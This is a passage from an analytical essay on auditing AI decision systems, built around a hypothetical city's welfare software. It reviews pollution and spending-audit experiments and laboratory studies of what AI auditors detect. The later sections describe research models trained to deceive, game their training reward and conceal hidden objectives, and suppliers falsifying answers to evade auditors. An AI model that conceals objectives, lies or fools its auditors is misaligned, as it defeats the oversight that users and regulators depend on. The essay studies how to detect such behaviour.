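Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to cover the choice of purpose through a "power test." It has four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. In the city's case, the auditor would record which officials decided to look for fraud, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without the software. The auditor would also check whether the city could leave its supplier without losing essential data, and whether its savings came partly from shifting work to applicants, such as collecting documents and filing appeals. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews.

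Ragnedda and Ruiu believe that the first question would have made it impossible to treat the choice between cost and need as a minor technical matter. That seems optimistic, because the actuaries knew that the software predicted cost, and the supplier chose cost partly because the programme was meant to save money. Asking about the target helps only if somebody with the authority to change it understands the answer and objects. The power test also has no pass mark. Ragnedda and Ruiu accept that auditors should not replace legislators, courts or affected communities, so someone else still has to decide which answers are unacceptable.

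Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch assign that decision to the public agency in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They complain that too many US state leaders ask how to use AI without first asking whether to use it. Before buying anything, they argue, an agency should ask residents what problems they face and which solutions without AI they would prefer. It should then publish an impact assessment for public comment, covering the alternatives and the evidence that the system works. The agency should go ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh" the potential harms, which is a stricter test than the break-even rule in the expected-value model. It should review the system within two years and stop using it if it no longer meets that test.

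Ozer and Hirsch would rule out some uses of AI without any assessment, including social scoring, emotion recognition, facial surveillance and predictive policing. Their first reason is that many evaluations have found these uses to do more harm than good. Better evidence from an audit could in principle overturn that finding. Their second reason is that these uses are incompatible with civil and human rights. If they are right about that, an audit showing that a facial surveillance system is accurate gives no reason to allow it.

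### Legitimacy that the audit has not earned

A favourable audit can mislead the public even if every finding in it is true. Suppose residents don't want the city to use software to investigate poor people at all. The city publishes a report showing that the software treats ethnic groups equally, and officials present it as a reply to the residents. Ragnedda and Ruiu call a related process "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, auditors measure how well the software predicts it, and the choice then has the authority of an audit in public. This can happen even when the auditor is honest. Keyes and colleagues admit in their satire that their audit gives the slurry company a "stamp of scientific approval".

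Hiring software is a real example. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) notes that suppliers advertise their bias audits, yet he knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one video interview tool, Retorio, found that it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Software that scored applicants at random would tend to pass a bias audit, because every group's impact ratio would be close to 1. Wang and colleagues do recommend partial lotteries for some scarce places, but an open lottery isn't presented as a measure of merit.

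Narayanan's evidence that suppliers benefited from these audits is the suppliers' publicity. That does not show how much passing an audit changes what employers, regulators or the public will accept. He also concedes that it is hard to test the related claim that small repairs delay deeper reform.

The problem is clearer when consent or legal authority is missing, because no measurement of the software can supply either. Clearview's accuracy figures could not show that people had agreed to the use of their faces. An applicant who needs benefits to pay the rent can hardly refuse the city's software, so applying for benefits is not free consent to it. Public bodies may also lack the authority to delegate a decision. Wang and colleagues warn that agencies often do not realise that buying such a system hands part of their policy-making to its developer. According to the Federation of American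 Scientists, New York State's LOADinG Act requires legal authorisation before a state agency uses an automated decision system. It separately requires a published impact assessment, so a good assessment does not make up for missing authorisation.

### How far the replies succeed

The health study is the best reply to the complaint that audits are too narrow. Obermeyer and colleagues were outsiders who had no contact with the supplier until they had finished, but they had the software's inputs, predictions and target, and data on the patients' later health. They questioned the target, and the supplier confirmed their result on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a new target combining health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients relative to white patients with the same score by 84%. Auditors can therefore examine a system's purpose, at least when an institution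 has a good aim and a bad measure of it. They can also study its effects. All four critics of predictive decisions later co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu et al., 2025), which treats a prediction system as an intervention whose effects researchers should estimate.

This reply is weaker when people dispute the aim. Narayanan asks whether jailing people for crimes they might commit would be just even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity. A wider audit could estimate how many crimes detention prevents and how many people lose their jobs because of it, but a legislature would still have to decide whether the state may detain people on that basis.

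Refusing AI also has a downside, because people will then make the decisions, and they may do worse. Narayanan cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm replaced judges' decisions about pretrial release. The algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, and it could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Human review of software does not guarantee protection either. In the health study, doctors made the final choice for many patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

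Against this, Narayanan cites Stevenson and Mayson, who asked survey respondents to choose between becoming the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify people who should be detained. Both findings can be true, because an algorithm may be better than judges at choosing whom to detain even if most detention is unjustified. But if courts will detain people anyway, rejecting the algorithm on principle could leave many more people in jail. The objection to purpose is therefore strongest when refusing the software would end the practice or when a better alternative is available. Wang and colleagues point out that simple formulas officials can calculate by hand are often as accurate as machine learning, so officials rarely have to choose only between complex software and unaided judgment.

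Finally, outside scrutiny has ended some bad systems. Oregon dropped a tool for screening families for child maltreatment after critics published evidence of racial bias in a similar tool from Pennsylvania. Epic, a health software company, stopped selling a one-size-fits-all tool for predicting sepsis after outside researchers found it much less accurate than the company had claimed. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check after its own pilot. These cases support using audits to reject systems, since a tool that doesn't work is a bad choice even for a good purpose. They don't show that passing an audit is enough to justify approving a system. Before the city considers a passing result, it needs legal authority to use the software and a reason it can defend to applicants for investigating them this way.

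## Field experiments on whether independent audits work

Even if the city has the legal authority and a defensible reason, it still needs to know how often auditors pass systems that they should fail, and whether hiring them differently would help. An auditor's report can't show how often the auditor is wrong, so researchers need to measure independently whatever the auditor examined. To compare ways of hiring auditors, they need to assign the arrangements at random, because organisations that volunteer for strict auditors probably have less to hide. Economists have done both in a field experiment on polluting factories and have used similar methods to study audits of public spending, but AI auditing has no comparable track record.

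### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of plants that are likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams need technical degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file inaccurate reports.

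*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

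Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By lot, 233 plants moved to the new system for two years and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
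- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

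Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system. Those plants' auditors had no warning and their pay did not depend on the results, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported under each system with what the engineers found.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention.

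The table covers all the pollutants. Its last row and the auditors' figures follow from the paper's estimates by simple arithmetic.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| False passes, as a share of readings over the limit | at least 65% | at least 14% |

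The paper's 29% figure is a share of all readings, including those from plants with no violations to hide. Someone relying on a pass needs to know the share of violations that auditors missed, which is in the last row. Those figures are minimums because some errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the welfare example, a pass no longer justified deployment once the auditor missed more than about 42% of bad systems. Gujarat's ordinary auditors missed well over that share of violations, while auditors in the new system missed well under it.

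Better auditors did not cause the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one.

### Which plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower among plants in the new system. Most of the reduction came from cleaner wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

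The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The rise was small because most of the plants that cleaned up had been so far over the limit that they remained over it afterwards.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It could order a utility to cut off a plant's electricity, and in the year before the study about 10% of the plants had lost a utility connection at least once. But plants that exceeded the limit by less than half received a closure warning or disconnection less than 10% of the time, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. An honest audit report was unlikely to bring a serious penalty for a plant slightly over the limit, so the plant had little reason to spend money on filters.

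Each year, between 26% and 36% of plants in each group also avoided the audit and filed no report, although the penalty was closure. The new system had little effect on this share. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the plants that stayed away under the old system included especially dirty ones, which even a perfectly honest auditor would have missed.

### What caused the honesty

Raji and colleagues cite this trial as evidence about who should choose and pay auditors, but the trial changed two other things as well. Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues say their sample was too small to test the changes separately.

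Some weaker evidence suggests that tying auditors' pay to accuracy mattered. The pollution that auditors reported in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, when pay began to depend on accuracy. The rechecks seem to have mattered too. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently rechecked became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might recheck those as well.

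The parts also probably depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors get work, no matter who paid them. Auditors who were paid more but never rechecked could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Auditors who were randomly assigned but paid the old fee couldn't afford to do the measurements. A government that copies only the central fund therefore can't count on getting the same result.

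Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that results might weaken over a longer period, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the evaluation, the regulator changed its rules in January 2015 so that all auditors would be assigned at random and have their work double-checked.

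### Audits of public spending

Government auditors don't need to please a client, so studies of them instead measure how much the prospect of an audit deters misconduct. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, typically around $8,800 per village. Normally a village had a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency. Olken randomly chose some subdistricts where officials were told before construction began that an audit was certain. He assigned whole subdistricts because an audit in one village might worry officials in the next.

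Olken worked out how much money went missing by comparing what each road had really cost with what the village claimed to have spent. His engineers dug ten holes in every road to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so Olken built four short test roads with known quantities of material to work out how much an honest builder would lose.

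In villages without the promise of an audit, about 28% of the spending was missing. The audits reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points, or nearly a third. The estimate varied with the method of analysis, and in one version the reduction was only 5 points and could have been due to chance.

The audits seem to have reduced missing spending mainly through the threat of being audited. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that had already had one audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for theirs. Prosecution was rare, but auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so officials risked public shame and losing votes. The audits reduced missing spending most where the village head faced re-election within two years.

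Almost 20% of the money was still missing even though every village knew that auditors were coming, perhaps because officials doubted that an inspection would lead to punishment. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most of these were failures of procedure. Half the villages had not kept their expenditure ledger correctly, and 38% had not followed the rules for tenders. Such findings tended to go with missing money, but they did not prove that anyone had stolen it.

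Some officials may also have moved to a form of favouritism that the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road. The average for all households in the survey was 30%. Olken thinks this was probably another way of profiting from the project, but he says officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work harder.

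He also tested monitoring by residents. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, in some cases with an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the effect on total missing spending was too small to distinguish from zero. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), whose paper is also called *Monitoring Corruption*, revisited this experiment and found that monitoring by residents had a large effect in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in audited villages. They argue that people may make less effort when they believe a credible authority is already checking. If so, an audit partly replaces local scrutiny, and its net benefit is smaller than it looks.

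Brazil has run audits by lottery on a much larger scale. Its anti-corruption programme picks municipalities at random and examines how they used federal funds. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) draws on 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020). Because the lottery drew some municipalities more than once, the researchers could test whether a past audit changed later conduct. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action against the municipality's officials or others involved 20% more likely.

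That 8% is a proportion of the existing level, so it is a much smaller effect than Olken's 8 percentage points. The two studies also tested different conditions, since Olken's villages knew their current project would be audited, while the Brazilian mayors had already been through one audit and faced only the chance of another. Using a model of how politicians respond to incentives, Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as legal penalties. This explanation depends on the model, so the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence for the reduction itself.

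### More inspections, little change

The team that reformed Gujarat's audits also tested whether more frequent inspections would improve compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the regulator's own staff visited plants more often. Of 960 heavily polluting plants, 481 were due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The extra visits were assigned at random, so inspectors could not choose where to go. Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly.

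Duflo and colleagues blame the poor targeting of the random visits. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants most likely to face a serious penalty in Gujarat. In the researchers' simulations, an inspection the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. This figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, which did not directly compare equal numbers of each kind of visit.

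The results of the two Gujarat experiments can be reconciled. The audit reform gave the regulator truthful figures about plants it was prepared to punish, while the inspection programme mostly sent officials to plants the regulator was not going to punish severely whatever they found. The regulator's discretion was useful even though its information about pollution was poor, and Duflo and colleagues calculate that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

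This also limits the argument for random checks that is based on inspection games. An oversight body that uses only random checks wastes many of them on organisations with little to find. It could instead send most inspectors where complaints or past results suggest trouble, and keep some visits random so that any organisation could be inspected. An oversight body that an operator has captured should have less discretion, because it could use that discretion to avoid the worst offenders.

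### From factories to software

The Gujarat results suggest that a city should not rely on an AI auditor's credentials alone. The old system had qualified teams, certificates and compulsory rotation, but its auditors still missed most violations. The same firms became much more accurate when the terms of their work changed. A city should therefore also ask who chose the firm, whether anyone will repeat a sample of its tests, and how much the supplier paid for the audit. If the tests in the report would cost more than the supplier paid, the auditor may not have run them all.

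Software audits are easier to recheck in one respect. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so an auditor and an engineer can get different readings even if both are honest. Someone auditing an AI system can store the exact version they tested, and a second team can run the same tests on that copy. This would expose invented or careless results, but it would not show whether the system performs differently once caseworkers start using it on new applicants.

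The larger difficulty is deciding what the second team should measure. In Gujarat, the limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and engineers used the same standard methods. The regulator could pay for accuracy because everyone accepted the engineers' readings as correct. Many AI harms have neither an agreed measure nor a legal limit. Since fairness tests can conflict, two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same welfare software without either making a mistake. A bonus for matching the second team would then reward the first team for guessing the second team's methods. Rechecking also wouldn't help if both teams measured the wrong thing, such as cost for the US health algorithm.

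The reform should therefore work best where a law or contract already sets a number, such as a maximum rate of wrongful flags for each group. Even there, auditors need time to learn a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where getting to know a client takes a lot of initial work, as in finance, a regulator may do better to assign auditors for several years. The same probably applies to AI.

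Penalties may be even harder to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant, Indonesian officials had to face their neighbours, and Brazilian audits made legal action more likely. An unaccountable operator faces none of these consequences. If penalties apply only in extreme cases, a supplier might fix software that wrongly flagged one group ten times as often as another but leave a twofold gap alone, much as Gujarat's moderately dirty plants did nothing.

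Finally, the experiments studied factories that were already running and projects that were already funded. They show that audits can reduce misconduct and, in one industry, how often auditors reported falsely, but nobody in them used a pass to decide whether to start something new. The false-pass rate of AI auditors could be far from either Gujarat figure. A regulator with a mandatory audit scheme could measure that rate by copying the Gujarat design, randomly assigning auditors to half the suppliers and sending a second team to retest a sample from both halves.

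## Laboratory tests of what an auditor can detect

Until a regulator runs such an experiment, the closest evidence on how often AI auditors miss faults comes from laboratory tests. Researchers give an auditor limited information about models whose faults they already know, then count how many the auditor finds. These tests can show whether an honest and skilled auditor could find a fault with the access given, but they can't predict how a paid auditor will behave.

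### What an auditor can see

A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, turns an input into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer converts the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces a score or probability for each possible answer. Suppose the city's welfare software is a neural network and flags two applicants. An auditor who sees only the answers sees two identical flags. With the output probabilities, the auditor also sees that the software gave one applicant a 51% chance of being worth investigating and the other 99%. With the activations from the inner, or "hidden", layers, the auditor can look for what the software detected about each applicant before producing an answer. Full white-box access adds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what every layer does, and the ability to retrain the model.

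Suppliers have reasons to resist deeper levels of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that activations may help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who tests the safety filters learns about weaknesses that an attacker could use. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and arranging secure access takes staff time.

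Safeguards exist for most of these risks. An auditor can run tests on the supplier's own servers without copying the model, or work in a secure room on the supplier's premises, much as more than 300 international inspectors do at nuclear sites. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published AI audits, notes that auditors of medical devices and IT systems already get full access. AI developers still decide what outsiders may see and often allow only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

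Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leave open when an auditor needs more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter, and can show that a fault exists but not that it is absent. For example, a black-box auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics can only collect conversations and look for pandering. If an auditor with white-box access finds that the model's activations don't even distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander than a set of conversations in which it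 didn't.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code and the supplier's own test results, which they call "outside-the-box" access. They reviewed many techniques but did not measure how much each level of access would improve a particular audit.

### Varying access, data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) made that measurement for three kinds of audit. Their auditor is a "probe", a small neural network that learns from examples with known answers. They varied how far into the model the probe could access, how many queries it learned from and how large it was, using size to represent the auditor's computing power. Access began with the model's answer alone, then added the output score or probabilities, then the hidden layers one by one from the output back towards the input. For every combination,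 they trained the probe, tested it on cases it had not seen and repeated this 64 times with different random choices.

The fairness task measures success by the average error of the estimate. The other two tasks use a detection score, which is the chance that the probe rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
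|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap (1,650 small classifiers) | Error falls by 1–3 percentage points | Error falls by 4–10 points, for all but the smallest probes | Error falls by 2–10 points |
| Detecting falsified answers (1,500 small classifiers) | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies (4 large language models) | Score rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

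In the fairness task, the probe estimates how much more often a classifier outputs yes for one group than for another. Goyal and colleagues trained the classifiers on invented data, rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others, so that the gaps varied widely. The probe estimated each gap from between 4 and 100 answers. Access added little because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of answers the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is chance. If an auditor compares 50 men with 50 women and the classifier flags about half of each, chance typically shifts the measured gap by 10 percentage points. With 5,000 of each, it shifts the gap by about 1 point.

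An auditor can also reduce the number of queries needed by choosing them carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only a model's outputs. It keeps two stand-in models that both fit the outputs so far, one with the largest plausible gap between groups and one with the smallest, and next queries the cases on which the two disagree most. On a hate speech classifier to which the researchers had added a large bias, the method needed an average of 144 queries to measure the gap in accuracy between groups to within 0.02, while ordinary sampling needed 5,956. On a commercial language model with a much smaller gap, the method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling 1,748. In both cases the auditor already knew the right answers and which group each text concerned.

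A developer can also falsify answers by reporting the model's answer to a different case from the one the auditor asked about. A probe that saw only the answers did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A yes or no doesn't reveal which input produced it, so an auditor would have to know the model already to notice the switch. The layer nearest the input helped more than the middle one, probably because it preserves more information about the input. The 0.69 in the table is an average that includes probes with a single query per model, which could do little better than guess at any level of access. Goyal and colleagues also tried a cruder kind of falsification, which the probe detected almost perfectly from the output score alone. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how carefully the developer falsifies the answers.

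### Lies and the price of a hidden layer

For the lie detection task, Goyal and colleagues used four publicly downloadable language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model labeled simple statements as true or false, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model instructed to deceive mislabeled a statement it otherwise labeled correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

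With 3,000 transcripts, the average score was 0.90 with no hidden layers and 0.98 with one. If the suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of honest replies misses about 30% of lies at an average score of 0.90, but only about 5% at 0.98.

The paper's most useful idea is that an auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another. On Mistral, a probe given output probabilities and 1,000 transcripts scored 0.856. A probe also given one of the model's hidden layers needed only 100 transcripts to score 0.849. A supplier that refuses to reveal the hidden layer could therefore offer 900 more transcripts instead, and the auditor would get about the same score.

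An auditor without the hidden layer needs more transcripts to match the score of one who has it, and the ratio grows as the target score rises. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without the layer matched 180 with it. With the layer and 1,000 transcripts, the score was 0.948, which no probe without hidden layers reached on Mistral. The ratio also varies between models. On Gemma, 3,000 transcripts without the layer were about as good as 100 with it, while on Llama and Qwen even 3,000 were not enough. A regulation that set one ratio for all models would therefore be wrong for most of them.

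These high scores apply only to the kind of lie the probe was trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the bell-curve assumption, a detector with the lower score would miss about three-quarters of lies. For some kinds of lie, deeper access or more transcripts made the result worse, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples. Better training material may solve much of this. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on a much broader collection of falsehoods also worked in new settings, and that internal readings could distinguish a lie from an honest answer even when two models gave the same denial.

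### Searching for a hidden objective

In all three of Goyal and colleagues' tasks, the auditor knows what to look for. A harder test is to give an auditor a model and ask what, if anything, is wrong with it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to game the scoring system used in its training and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model and read its replies did not.

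This is the most vivid evidence for the position of Casper and colleagues, but it comes from one game with one model and only one black-box team. Because the successful auditors had both the training data and the weights, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

To create a repeatable test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model, using a different set of tools in each round, and made ten guesses about the behaviour. They counted a success if any guess was right.

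The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, a black-box method in which a second AI model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. None of the tools that read or altered the target's internals did as well, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because targets then falsely reported having faults.

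Internal access did sometimes help. With ordinary conversation, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. A tool that labels patterns in the model's activations raised that to 8, but two black-box tools raised it to 15. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use the evidence its tools produced. For instance, it might receive a clear clue about computer code and keep asking general questions. The benefit of access therefore depends on how well the auditor can use it, and the ranking might reverse with a more capable investigator.

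The two studies' results are compatible, because the human teams included people who could search the training data and the AI investigator had no tools for doing so. The best black-box tools also require more access than a public chat window provides, since the auditor must be able to make the model continue plain text or start its reply with chosen words. "Black-box" can therefore mean different levels of access, and an auditor who asks only for "black-box access" may get too little.

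Detection depended heavily on how the developer had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found the hidden behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. If every miss counts as a false pass, the average tool would pass 48.7% of bad systems even in the easiest group, which is above the welfare city's limit of 42%. The best tool missed only about 13% in that group but lost almost all of its advantage in the hardest one, and the city would not know which group its own software resembled.

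### Matching access to the harm

These tests narrow Casper and colleagues' claim by showing that black-box access is too little for some audits but nearly enough for others. The auditor therefore needs to decide which harm to look for before negotiating over access.

If the city mainly fears that its software wrongly flags some groups more than others, it should use its bargaining power to get data. The auditor needs thousands of past cases with the software's outputs, the applicants' groups and what investigators eventually found. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the same kind of data to discover that the US health algorithm had the wrong target, because the evidence was in patients' later health, not in the algorithm's inner layers. However, asking for data replaces a dispute about the supplier's trade secrets with one about applicants' private records, which may be more serious in a high-risk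 setting. Efficient methods like that of Hartmann and colleagues are valuable partly because fewer queries can mean less personal data. The city still needs an inspection of the software's internals if it also wants to check for the hidden stereotypes that Bogen warns about.

If the city doubts that the supplier is reporting the software's answers truthfully, it needs activations that it can check against the inputs or, more simply, a copy of the software that its auditor can run without the supplier. More answers from the supplier won't help. If the city plans to use a chatbot to advise applicants and fears that it will deceive them, access to a single hidden layer may provide most of the benefit of full access, but the city should ask whether the auditor trained the detector on the kind of deception the city fears. If the city is concerned about hidden objectives, it has reason to request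 the widest access, including training data, and enough time for the auditor to use it.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access: black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, partial internal access for large jumps in capability, and full internal access where, for example, the decision to deploy depends on the result. This is sensible for the dangerous capabilities they have in mind. In the city's case, it could mistakenly lead to a requirement for full access because the stakes for applicants are high, even though access to the weights would improve a fairness estimate only slightly.

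An auditee can also shape the evidence that reaches the auditor, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Even if neither happens, the auditor may be testing the wrong thing. Cen and Alur say an advantage of black-box audits is that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the auditor tests the product people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that researchers could not reproduce a chatbot's behaviour through the interface that companies offer to programmers. The chatbot adds its own instructions, document searches and personal settings, which outsiders can't inspect separately. For a city chatbot, the auditor should therefore test the finished service as well as the underlying model.

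### How far the laboratory results carry over

The fairness and falsification tasks used small classifiers, each with five inputs and trained on invented data. Real welfare records contain errors, gaps and many more variables. The language models are closer to real products, but their faults are artificial. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour added by a narrow round of training may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually. The lies in Goyal and colleagues' study mostly concern simple facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city.

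Unlike a real auditor, the researchers also knew which replies were lies and what behaviour had been planted in each model. Goyal and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of replies labelled as lies or honest answers to train their probes, and someone auditing a new model would first have to obtain such labels. All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model.

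No organisation was under audit in these experiments, so nobody delayed documents, argued over the scope or decided whether to rehire the auditor. Better methods may improve on the laboratory scores, but an auditor with incentives like those in Gujarat's old system can fall well short of them.

Laboratory tests are more useful for rejecting an audit than for trusting one. If an auditor who sees only the supplier's reported answers detects careful falsification no better than chance, a pass is equally likely whether or not the supplier cheated. A city that thought there was a 30% chance of cheating before the audit should still think so after reading the report.

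## Laws that require audits, and what New York City's law produced

The welfare city may not get to decide what evidence is enough, because several laws now set the checks that a high-risk system needs before anyone uses it. These laws differ mainly in who does the checking and what happens after a bad result.

### What the EU accepts

If the city were in the EU, its software could go into use without any outsider examining it. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including welfare, hiring, education, policing and migration, Article 43 has the supplier carry out the conformity assessment, under a procedure called "internal control". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the supplier verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's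 requirements and checks its design process.

The remaining area is biometrics, such as facial recognition. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a supplier of these systems that has applied the EU's official technical standards can either assess itself or use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The supplier must use a notified body if the standards don't exist yet or if it has applied only part of them. When the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.

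AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery follows the rules for the product. Some of these products need an outside assessment, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies that including high-risk AI does not automatically mean a notified body must assess the product. The manufacturer can still rely on official standards if the product's own law allows it.

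In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. According to the amending regulation, they did so because technical standards, national authorities and assessment procedures were late. As a stopgap, bodies already approved under certain product laws may assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the rules for products start to apply.

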